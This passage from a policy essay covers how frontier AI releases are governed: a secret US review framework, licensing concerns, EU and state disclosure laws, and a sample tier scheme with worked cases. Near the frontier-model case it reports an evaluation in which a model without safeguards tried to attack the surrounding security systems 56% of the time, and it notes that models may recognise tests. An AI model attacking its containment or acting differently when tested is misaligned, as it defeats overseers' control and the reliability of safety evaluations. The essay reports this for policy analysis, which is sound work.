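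CAISI ran more tests, and on 7 July the administration cleared the model for a wide launch, as Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had made many changes during the talks, but he did not describe them, according to Fortune (2026).

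A delay of 13 days is short compared with the 90 days the biology panel may take. But nobody outside the talks knows what CAISI tested, what the government asked OpenAI to change, or what result would have led the government to refuse. Other developers could therefore learn little from the case except that they should expect to negotiate.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with staff from leading AI companies.

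Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people at or near those meetings. They told Axios that it defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

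This definition differs from the one in the order, which depends on a threshold of cyber ability and does not mention whether a model is open or closed. If the reports are accurate, the framework added conditions that aren't in the public order.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions. Late versions are better evidence of what the public will receive. But a review then would come too late to address dangers that arise inside a company, such as the testing failures behind the Hugging Face break-in.

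The government has also reduced what the public learns from its tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

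### Whether this amounts to licensing

A licensing system requires people to get permission before they act, and an authority can refuse it. The June controls on Anthropic were clearly a licensing requirement, although they covered only two models and only foreign users. The request to OpenAI had no stated legal force, but OpenAI waited for approval. As far as outsiders know, the framework lets a company decline to take part.

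The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is left-leaning and disagrees politically with the administration, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June.

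The administration's answer is that the order calls the framework voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. This is literally consistent with the export controls, because the disclaimer limits only what that part of the order authorises, and the Commerce Department seems to have relied on a separate law. But the distinction does little to reassure a developer if the government can still take its model off the market ten days after promising not to require permission.

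Breaking Defense (2026) quotes a narrower objection from Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group. A company that refuses to hand over its model can still be given the label, which the NSA applies using a test that the company can't see or contest. If customers, insurers or other agencies began to treat the label as a sign of danger, it would matter even to a company that refused to participate.

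The absence of a statute is a more serious problem. Just Security pointed out that the president could not create a mandatory permit system unless an existing law or a new act of Congress authorized it, and predicted that courts would quickly block any attempt. In practice, the courts offer weak protection, because a lawsuit can take far longer than the delay it challenges. OpenAI got its approval in under two weeks, and a company in that position would have little reason to sue a government that it needs as a customer and regulator.

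Even a statute could be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, classify restrictions on open release or on access through a programming interface as *prior restraint*, which is government action that blocks expression before it happens. American courts are usually hostile to prior restraint. But Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights, so the outcome would depend partly on whether a court regarded releasing a model as speech.

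Critics also worry about favouritism. The Center for American Progress argues that, without public criteria, a president could give early access to one political party but not the other, or hold back a company while approving a rival in which the president's family had invested. These abuses are hypothetical, but the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and in February had ordered federal agencies to stop using them. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the June controls as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited the controls by describing Mythos as too dangerous for the public.

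No public evidence shows which explanation is right, and a fair process would have made it easier to tell. If the Commerce Department had published a reason and applied it to every model with the same weakness, observers could have used Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could do the same things to test whether the government was consistent.

There is a reasonable case for giving officials a power like this. If someone had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, hundreds of millions of users would have had access to a dangerous tool, and writing a regulation would have taken months. Even Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so through a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Officials could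 then still act within days, but would have to justify their decisions afterwards.

### Who gains from a private rulebook

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic saw a draft of the framework and sent edits in late July, according to Fortune (2026). A White House official said the administration was consulting many more companies. But firms that officials did not invite to the August meetings could not read the resulting framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that these firms included most open-source developers. A coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

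The advantage to large firms may be smaller than this suggests. A developer well below the frontier probably doesn't have to prepare for a review, while the large firms face the delays. The disadvantage begins when a smaller company approaches the threshold. It has to plan a launch, raise money and build secure facilities without knowing whether officials will want a month to review its model, whereas its larger rivals know the terms and may have helped write them.

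Companies could also gain or lose from the choice of trusted partners. A security firm that gets a powerful model months before its competitors can sell a better product. If firms qualified by meeting a public standard, those competitors could try to meet it too, but at present they can't find out what they would need to qualify.

Foreign developers have an extra reason not to submit their models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that submitting a model to an American intelligence agency for secret evaluation may raise security concerns in the developer's home country. The NSA hacks foreign computer systems as part of its work, so a model that is good at hacking could be useful to it. The order requires protections on how the government uses the models, but the public can't read those either.

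### What secrecy protects

Some secrecy is justified. Tech Policy Press notes that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can and can't detect. Secret test questions also give more reliable results, because a model is much less likely to have seen them during training.

These reasons apply to the contents of the test, but not to every rule around it. A government can publish the compute threshold above which it reviews models, how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how to ask for a second opinion, all without revealing any exploits. A separate Tech Policy Press article proposes a similar division, with classified red-teaming tests and a public screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

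A public screen would inevitably flag some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but it would only trigger a review. If the screen's threshold were low, a false alarm would mean a few days of testing for the developer, and the final decision would still rest on the classified results.

Publishing the threshold itself is harder, because a developer that knew the score at which a model is covered could train its model to score just below it in tests. The government could describe the threshold in words, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and keep the tasks and scores secret. OpenAI already publishes a description like this for its Critical level.

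### Independent assessors and public criteria

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed two changes to the order and would keep the rest. The group is mainly concerned that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

It suggests that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from among the *federally funded research and development centers*, non-profit laboratories that do long-term work for government agencies. Examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure buildings, staff with security clearances and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make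 the final decision.

This would solve a problem that METR and OpenAI's other embedded evaluators have not, because an AI company could not retaliate by ending the assessor's access without also defying the government. It would do less to make the review independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint the assessors and already pays for much of their work. An assessor might correct a technical error but hesitate to report that officials had treated one company more harshly than another. Publishing how often the NSA rejected an assessor's advice would help, and it need not reveal anything about the tests.

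The extra step would also take time, which the Federation thinks is manageable because the centres already work under government contracts. It might fit into 30 days, depending on whether the assessors tested alongside the NSA or waited for it to finish.

Under the second proposal, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, with advice from the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. This seems the easier of the two proposals to adopt, because Anthropic already publishes who may apply to its own trusted-access programme, what evidence they need and how long most decisions take. Publishing those rules has not revealed how its classifiers work. A government version could list functions, such as operating a power grid or maintaining widely used software, along with the security controls an applicant needs. Officials would still have to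 choose among qualified applicants if places were limited, but a rejected hospital, for example, would know whether it had failed a requirement or lost out to another qualified applicant.

Neither change gives a developer a right of appeal, which would probably require an act of Congress. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (18 November 2026), Martin and Kelly go further, arguing that limits on both developing and releasing frontier models can be verified, reported and independently audited. An auditor could then check whether the government and the company had each followed the rules, which is impossible while the rules are secret.

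### Leaving out open-weight models

According to Axios' sources, the framework excludes open models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same from three people familiar with the policy, and notes that open models did not yet match the best closed American ones.

That gap is the best argument for the exclusion. If a closed model with the same abilities has been on sale for months, officials have already had a chance to study the danger and defenders have had some time to prepare. Review would also burden small open-source projects that could not manage a month's delay.

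Another argument is that the framework would not reach the most capable open models, because Chinese companies make them. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The framework relies on companies that want a good relationship with Washington. The administration has considered other measures against Chinese models, such as making American companies that host them accept liability for security breaches.

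But both arguments leave out the American developer that is first to publish the weights of a model above the threshold. A government would most want to examine that release beforehand, because an order like the one on Fable could not undo it.

The exclusion may also have an unintended effect. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that it could help Chinese open-source companies, which would face no review while their closed American competitors did. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration was more worried about a few closed companies dominating AI than about Chinese competition.

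A narrower exemption would keep most of the benefit. An open model could skip review if it performed no better on a public screen than models already available for download, and nearly all open models would qualify. If it performed better, the developer would let the government test it before publishing the weights. This review would still not reach a Chinese laboratory that refused to cooperate, but it would cover the American releases that add the most risk.

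### Disclosure duties in the EU, California and New York

The other main approach lets companies release models without permission but requires them to assess the risks, publish their safety policies and report accidents. The EU's AI Act is binding, though its Code of Practice is voluntary.

| Law | Duties up to release | Reporting accidents | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess and reduce serious risks; go ahead only if the company judges the remaining risk acceptable; send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission can test a model, fine its developer, or order it off the market |
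| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a summary of the risk assessment with each new frontier model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar publication duties | Within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

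Suppose a large developer finishes a model that can find unknown flaws in browsers. Under SB 53, the developer must already have a public framework that explains how it decides whether such a model is too dangerous. When it releases the model, it publishes a summary of what its assessment found and whether outsiders took part. California's attorney general could seek a fine if the developer ignored its framework, but the state could not stop the release if the developer followed a weak one.

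The EU can do more. Under the code, the company would usually need an independent evaluation and would give officials a detailed report by the time the model went on sale, but it would not need their approval first. The Commission's power to remove a model applies after release, as the American export controls did, but it comes from a published law that lets developers challenge decisions in court.

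Disclosure gives outsiders something to check, and it applies to every covered company in the same way. Because officials can enforce a published framework, developers have a reason to avoid promises they can't keep, though they might respond by promising less. To discourage companies from publishing documents that hide what they know, SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also protects employees who report serious dangers.

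The weakness is that the company still judges whether its own model is safe enough. In California, it can also redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from what it publishes. METR's work at Anthropic showed that readers may need those details most. The maximum fines are tiny for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the American laws depend more on publicity and the threat of other lawsuits than on their penalties.

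These laws are broader than the White House framework in that a model and developer that meet the other thresholds are not exempt from the main safety duties just because the model's weights are open. The laws would be much harder to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in the jurisdiction.

### Comparison with biology's review body

Seven weeks after the AI order, the US government issued a biology policy that also relies on a central review, but a much more open one.

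| | US biology policy (July 2026) | US AI order and framework | EU, California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes, although "substantial risk" is undefined | No; the test is classified and the framework unpublished | Yes |
| Time limits | A recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or 30 in urgent cases | Up to 30 days of access; no public deadline for a decision | No approval to wait for |
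| Independence | Named experts without conflicts of interest, but the funding agency decides | The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials | The company decides; the EU code usually requires outside evaluators |
| Reach over private work | Mainly institutions with federal life-science funding | Voluntary for closed models; export controls can compel companies | Mandatory for large developers above the thresholds |

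A virologist who disagrees with the biology panel can argue that it misapplied the definition. The definition may be vague, but the virologist, the university and the panel are all using the same one. An AI developer can't point to such a definition under the order. The biology panel must also publish an annual report on its recommendations, whereas the public learned about the GPT-5.6 review mainly from leaks and company announcements.

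The AI order's 30-day review period is shorter than biology's 90 days, but it doesn't oblige officials to reach a decision, and the order has no rule for what happens if they need longer. A useful deadline would let the company go ahead with the release when time ran out, unless officials gave a written reason for extending the review.

In biology, the reviewer is also separate from the decision-maker. The funding agency can ignore good advice from the review panel, but the separation leaves a record of their disagreement. Under the AI order, one official can both set the threshold and apply it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes independent assessors, which would make the two systems more alike.

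The biology policy has much less power over private work, because it relies mainly on the threat of withholding grants. Frontier AI companies don't depend on research grants, so a similar policy would barely affect them. The laws in the EU, California and New York solve this by applying to developers however they are funded. The US government applied export law to Anthropic. This worked within hours, but export law was designed to control who abroad receives a technology, not to decide whether a model is safe enough for the public.

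## A sample tier scheme applied to three cases

AI companies have published detailed thresholds, but they decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one. The US biology policy has deadlines and an outside review panel, but little power over private work. The scheme in the table is an illustration that combines parts of both, and nobody uses it. A dagger (†) marks an inference, meaning a rule that comes from no published policy.

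| Tier | Threshold | Testing required | Reviewer | Permitted release | Re-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No plausible chance of reaching a higher threshold | Short automated comparison with the parent or previous model | One member of a review committee | Any, including open weights | After 12 months |
| Tracked | Could help people cause significant but not severe harm | Full automated tests, then expert probing if the scores are worrying | The whole committee, with at least five members and no conflicts of interest | Public service with filters; weights only for verified researchers | After 6 months |
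| High | Could help beginners make a known biological or chemical weapon, or automate attacks on reasonably well-protected computers | Expert red-teaming, tests of a version that doesn't refuse, and outside attacks on the safeguards | The committee and an independent evaluator | Public service with stronger filters; restricted functions for vetted users; no open weights† | After 3 months |
| Critical | Could help experts create a highly dangerous new biological threat, or find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | The same tests on isolated computers, plus a safety case | The committee and an outside body that can refuse permission† | None at first; selected partners once the outside body accepts the safety case† | Every month, and before each wider release† |

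The parts without a dagger come from these sources:

| Part | Source |
|---|---|
| Thresholds | OpenAI for Low, High and Critical; Google for Tracked, though Google has no such level for cyberattacks, so using it for them is an inference |
| Testing | OpenAI for automated tests followed by deeper study; Google for the comparison with an earlier model and the safety case; OpenAI for isolated computers |
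| Reviewers | NIH's draft biosafety policy for the single member; the U.S. government for the committee of five; the EU code for the independent evaluator |
| Release | Özcan and colleagues for verified downloads; OpenAI's and Anthropic's trusted-access programmes for vetted users |
| Re-review | The U.S. government for 12 months; OpenAI for six; Anthropic's schedule of risk reports for three |

Five more rules apply at every tier:

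- If reviewers can't rule out a higher tier, they use it for the time being. OpenAI already does this.
- Each approval lists the findings that would reverse it. OpenAI similarly records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold.
- A research project belongs in the tier of the most dangerous model or information it could plausibly produce.†
- An approval lapses on its re-review date unless the reviewers renew it.†
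- Safeguards affect who may use a model, but not its tier.†

The last rule differs from the Oxford proposal, in which safeguards can move a model into a lower tier. Someone who steals the weights and runs them without filters gets the model's full ability, so it is safer to record ability and safeguards separately.

The thresholds taken from OpenAI may change when the company rewrites its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

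### A customer service model

A retailer *fine-tunes* a small open-weight model, which means training it further on a narrow set of examples, in this case 50,000 past conversations about deliveries and refunds. The parent model is in the Low tier. The fine-tuned model can look up orders but can't browse the web or run code.

The new model also belongs in the Low tier. Under a similar rule at OpenAI, a fine-tuned version of a model below the company's High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly.

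One committee member compares the new model with its parent on short tests of biology and hacking. The check might take an hour, and if the results are not unusual, the retailer may release the model in any form. Google also considers a model's origin, size and general benchmark scores when deciding whether it has changed enough to need a full assessment.

Fine-tuning might weaken the model's refusals, as even harmless-looking retraining sometimes does. This matters little here because the parent was in the Low tier for lack of ability, and its refusals prevented little harm. It would matter much more if the parent were a High model that was safe to release only because it refused certain requests. The retailer would then need to test the safeguards again, even if fine-tuning had added no dangerous abilities.

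A Low classification means only that severe misuse is unlikely. The model could still invent a refund policy or reveal a customer's address, problems that fall under consumer and privacy law.

The retailer would need a new review within the year if it switched to a larger parent model or let the model run code. It would also need one if the parent turned out to belong in a higher tier, since that error would carry over to every model built from it.

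### A frontier model with uncertain hacking ability

A developer's newest model solves 18 of 20 hacking exercises. It also builds a working attack on a well-protected browser, but only after an expert gives it two hints. To reach the Critical threshold, a model must be able to attack many well-protected systems without human help. The testers have not shown that the model can do this, but they can't rule it out.

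The reviewers therefore treat the model as Critical from that day. The developer moves the work to isolated computers, restricts the model's network access and tools, and monitors every run. OpenAI took similar steps when it had the same doubt about Astra. The developer also stops large training runs until it has specified adequate safeguards, and allows no one outside the company except testers to access the model. An independent team has 20 working days to settle the question.

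The team has to decide how many failures would be enough to conclude that the model is below the threshold. A model that can break into a well-protected system on one attempt in ten would still fail 30 independent attempts in a row about 4% of the time, so 30 straight failures are fairly good evidence that its success rate is below 10%. But an attacker could let the model try hundreds of times, so even a 1% success rate could matter. Ruling that out with similar confidence takes about 300 straight failures. Even then, the result is reliable only if the testers can get the model to do its best.

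If the model keeps failing without hints, the committee and the evaluator can move it from the Critical tier to High. The developer may then offer it to the public with strong filters and reserve the hacking functions for vetted users. If the model breaks into several systems unaided, it stays in Critical, and the developer must write a safety case before even selected partners can use it.

The safety case has to cover attacks by the model itself as well as by malicious users. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model working on extremely hard hacking tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56% of the time, and Astra never did (OpenAI). A result like Astra's could help persuade an outside body to allow a limited release. But it should not lower the tier, because a well-behaved model can still help a criminal who gets past its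 refusals, and the model may have recognised the test.

### A project to make a model better at dangerous biology

A safety group wants to retrain an open-weight biology model whose developer excluded data on viruses that infect people from its training. The group would add that data and train the model to predict which mutations help those viruses evade immunity. It hopes to learn how easily someone else could restore the ability the developer tried to leave out.

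The open model is in the Tracked tier, but the retrained version might help an expert develop a dangerous new virus. The reviewers can't rule this out, so they classify the project as Critical.

US biology policy would probably not stop the project, because the U.S. government generally does not prohibit purely computational work.

The committee brings in a virologist and a security engineer and asks whether a safer experiment would answer the same question. The group could train a small model without data on one family of viruses that infect only bacteria, then retrain it on that family and measure how much of the missing ability returns. This would test how well withholding data works, and it would not produce a model that knows more about human viruses.

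The committee rejects the original project and approves the substitute in the Low tier. It would reconsider only if the substitute gave an unclear result and a real decision depended on the answer, such as whether to publish the weights of a stronger model. The outside body would also have to agree. The group would then train the model on isolated computers, report only how much ability returned, and delete the weights.

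The group could use the information-hazard forms from Atanda and colleagues for publication decisions. The forms take under 30 minutes before a project starts and about an hour once it is under way, which is a small burden for work of this kind.

The original project could move to a lower tier if the substitute and similar experiments showed that retraining restores too little ability to help an expert develop a dangerous virus. The substitute might instead show that the open model is in the wrong tier. If a day of retraining on a rented computer restores the missing ability, anyone who has downloaded the open model may be able to do something similar with human viruses. OpenAI suggests that testers fine-tune a model before its developer releases the weights, to measure what an attacker could add. The open model's weights are already public, so its developer can no longer use the finding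 to decide whether to publish them.

### When the first screen is wrong

The reviewers in these cases had time to think about one project. An organisation with hundreds of projects needs a quick screen to decide which ones deserve that attention.

Suppose an organisation has 200 projects, of which four are dangerous. Its screen catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, the screen catches 3.6 dangerous projects, misses 0.4 and raises 9.8 false alarms. Only about 27% of the flagged projects are dangerous, because harmless projects outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1.

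The organisation could add a second screen that is as accurate as the first, with errors independent of the first screen's. The table shows the results if a project needs one flag to go to strict review and if it needs two.

| Rule for strict review | Dangerous projects missed, on average | False alarms, on average | Share of flags that are right | Chance of missing at least one dangerous project |
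|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen only | 0.4 | 9.8 | 27% | 34% |
| Two screens, and both must flag | 0.76 | 0.5 | 87% | 57% |
| Two screens, and either can flag | 0.04 | 19.1 | 17% | 4% |

Requiring both flags raises the share of correct flags to about 87%, but the organisation misses almost twice as many dangerous projects. Compared with one screen, it avoids 9.3 false alarms and misses 0.36 more dangerous projects. Leaving aside the resources the second screen takes, this is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous project is less than about 26 times as bad as an unnecessary review.

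If a missed danger is worse than that, the organisation should strictly review any project that either screen flags. This is usually the better rule for the most serious risks, because a false alarm might delay a project by a few weeks, while a missed project could contribute to a pandemic. The organisation would then strictly review about 23 projects instead of 200, and would have time to examine each one carefully.

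This suggests starting with a quick, oversensitive screen and then strictly reviewing the projects it flags. The organisation should not reject a project because of the screen alone, since more than four in five flags would be wrong. It makes sense to require two people to agree that a flagged project is safe before clearing it, because one mistaken clearance could let through a dangerous project that the screen had caught.

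A second screen helps much less if it misses the same things as the first. If both reviewers read the researcher's description, they may both overlook a danger that the researcher left out. The second reviewer should therefore look at different evidence, such as the training data or the code.

The accuracy figures in this example are invented, and a real organisation may not know how accurate its own screen is. It could estimate this by adding fictional proposals, some of them dangerous, to the queue.† If the screen caught 18 of 20 dangerous ones, its true catch rate would probably be between 68% and 99%. A random audit would be less informative. After a single screen, the roughly 187 unflagged projects contain an average of 0.4 dangerous ones, so even auditing 25% of them, the maximum in the US biology policy, would find an average of 0.1.

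### How many tiers to have

A tier is useful only if it changes what someone has to do. In 2025 OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no practical part in its work. The Low and Tracked tiers in the sample scheme differ in who reviews the model and who may download its weights. An organisation that never published weights and sent every model to a full committee could merge the two tiers.

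Each additional tier also adds a boundary that reviewers can get wrong. If the tiers are closer together than the measurement error, the classification means little. This happened in the earlier expected-harm example, where a tenfold uncertainty covered all three tiers.

If a scheme has too few tiers, the next step up may be a complete halt, so developers are more tempted to rule out a danger too readily. An intermediate tier lets them admit doubt without a complete halt.

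### Who may lower a tier

Any reviewer should be able to raise a tier at once, because a mistaken increase is easy to reverse. Lowering a tier should require new evidence and the agreement of two reviewers, at least one of them from outside the organisation.† Caputo and colleagues similarly propose larger safety buffers in higher tiers, and stronger proof before anyone can shrink them.

US biology policy already has an outside check of this kind. A university's review entity can change the safety plan for a risky project, but it must report the change to the funding agency for approval (U.S. government).

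The evidence also has to be about the model's ability. OpenAI used to check its safeguards by repeating capability tests on the protected model, but now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses every question gets a low score, no matter what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Under the sample scheme, reviewers would therefore lower a tier only after testing a version that doesn't refuse.

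A competitor's release of a similar model would not lower the tier either.† It might reduce the marginal risk, which Google considers when deciding whether a release is acceptable, but it would not make the developer's own model less capable.

### When reviewers disagree

The higher tier should apply while reviewers disagree.† Otherwise, a developer could release a model during the argument and make the outcome irrelevant.

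OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of its internal safety group and can make decisions without it. OpenAI says the group can't "filibuster", though the board may reverse the leaders' decisions. Atanda and colleagues also leave the final decision to an organisation's leaders. These arrangements prevent deadlock, but they let people with a stake in the work overrule those who doubt its safety.

The sample scheme also needs a way to break deadlocks, since one reviewer could hold up a harmless project indefinitely. After ten working days, an outside referee could settle the dispute and give written reasons.† The organisation could publish how often the referee overruled a reviewer in each direction, which would help outsiders see whether the process was too lax or too strict.

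Some disagreements arise because the rules are unclear. For example, US ethics boards that reviewed the same low-risk study reached four different kinds of decision. Under the 2026 biology policy, federal officials may review a sample of studies to see whether agencies apply the rules consistently (U.S. government). AI reviewers could check for consistency by sending one case to several committees, then rewrite any definition that led to different answers.

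### Splitting work to stay below a threshold

A developer can avoid a full assessment by making a large change in several small steps. Suppose the rules require a full assessment when a model's score on dangerous tasks rises by 25%, and each update raises it by 8%. If reviewers compare each update with the one before, they never order an assessment. If they compare it with the last version that had a full assessment, the third update triggers one, because three increases of 8% compound to 26%. Google uses the last fully assessed version as its baseline when it looks for meaningful new abilities.

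That rule doesn't cover a research project that someone has divided into parts. One team might collect data on dangerous viruses, another might write the training software, and a third might train the model. Each proposal could seem harmless by itself. Reviewers should therefore assess projects together if they share data, model weights or a common purpose, even if different teams submit them.†

They should also add up small releases. Google may skip a full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. This is reasonable for a single release, but 50 of them could amount to a broad release that nobody has fully assessed.

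In a large company, almost every project shares some staff or computers with another, so a rule that adds connected projects together could, if applied literally, put the whole company in the Critical tier. The reviewer needs to ask whether the combined work could produce something dangerous that no part could produce alone. Employees may notice such a danger before a reviewer does, and OpenAI lets any of its staff report a possible violation of its framework. If two companies split a project, however, reviewers might miss the connection unless both companies sent their proposals to the same outside body.
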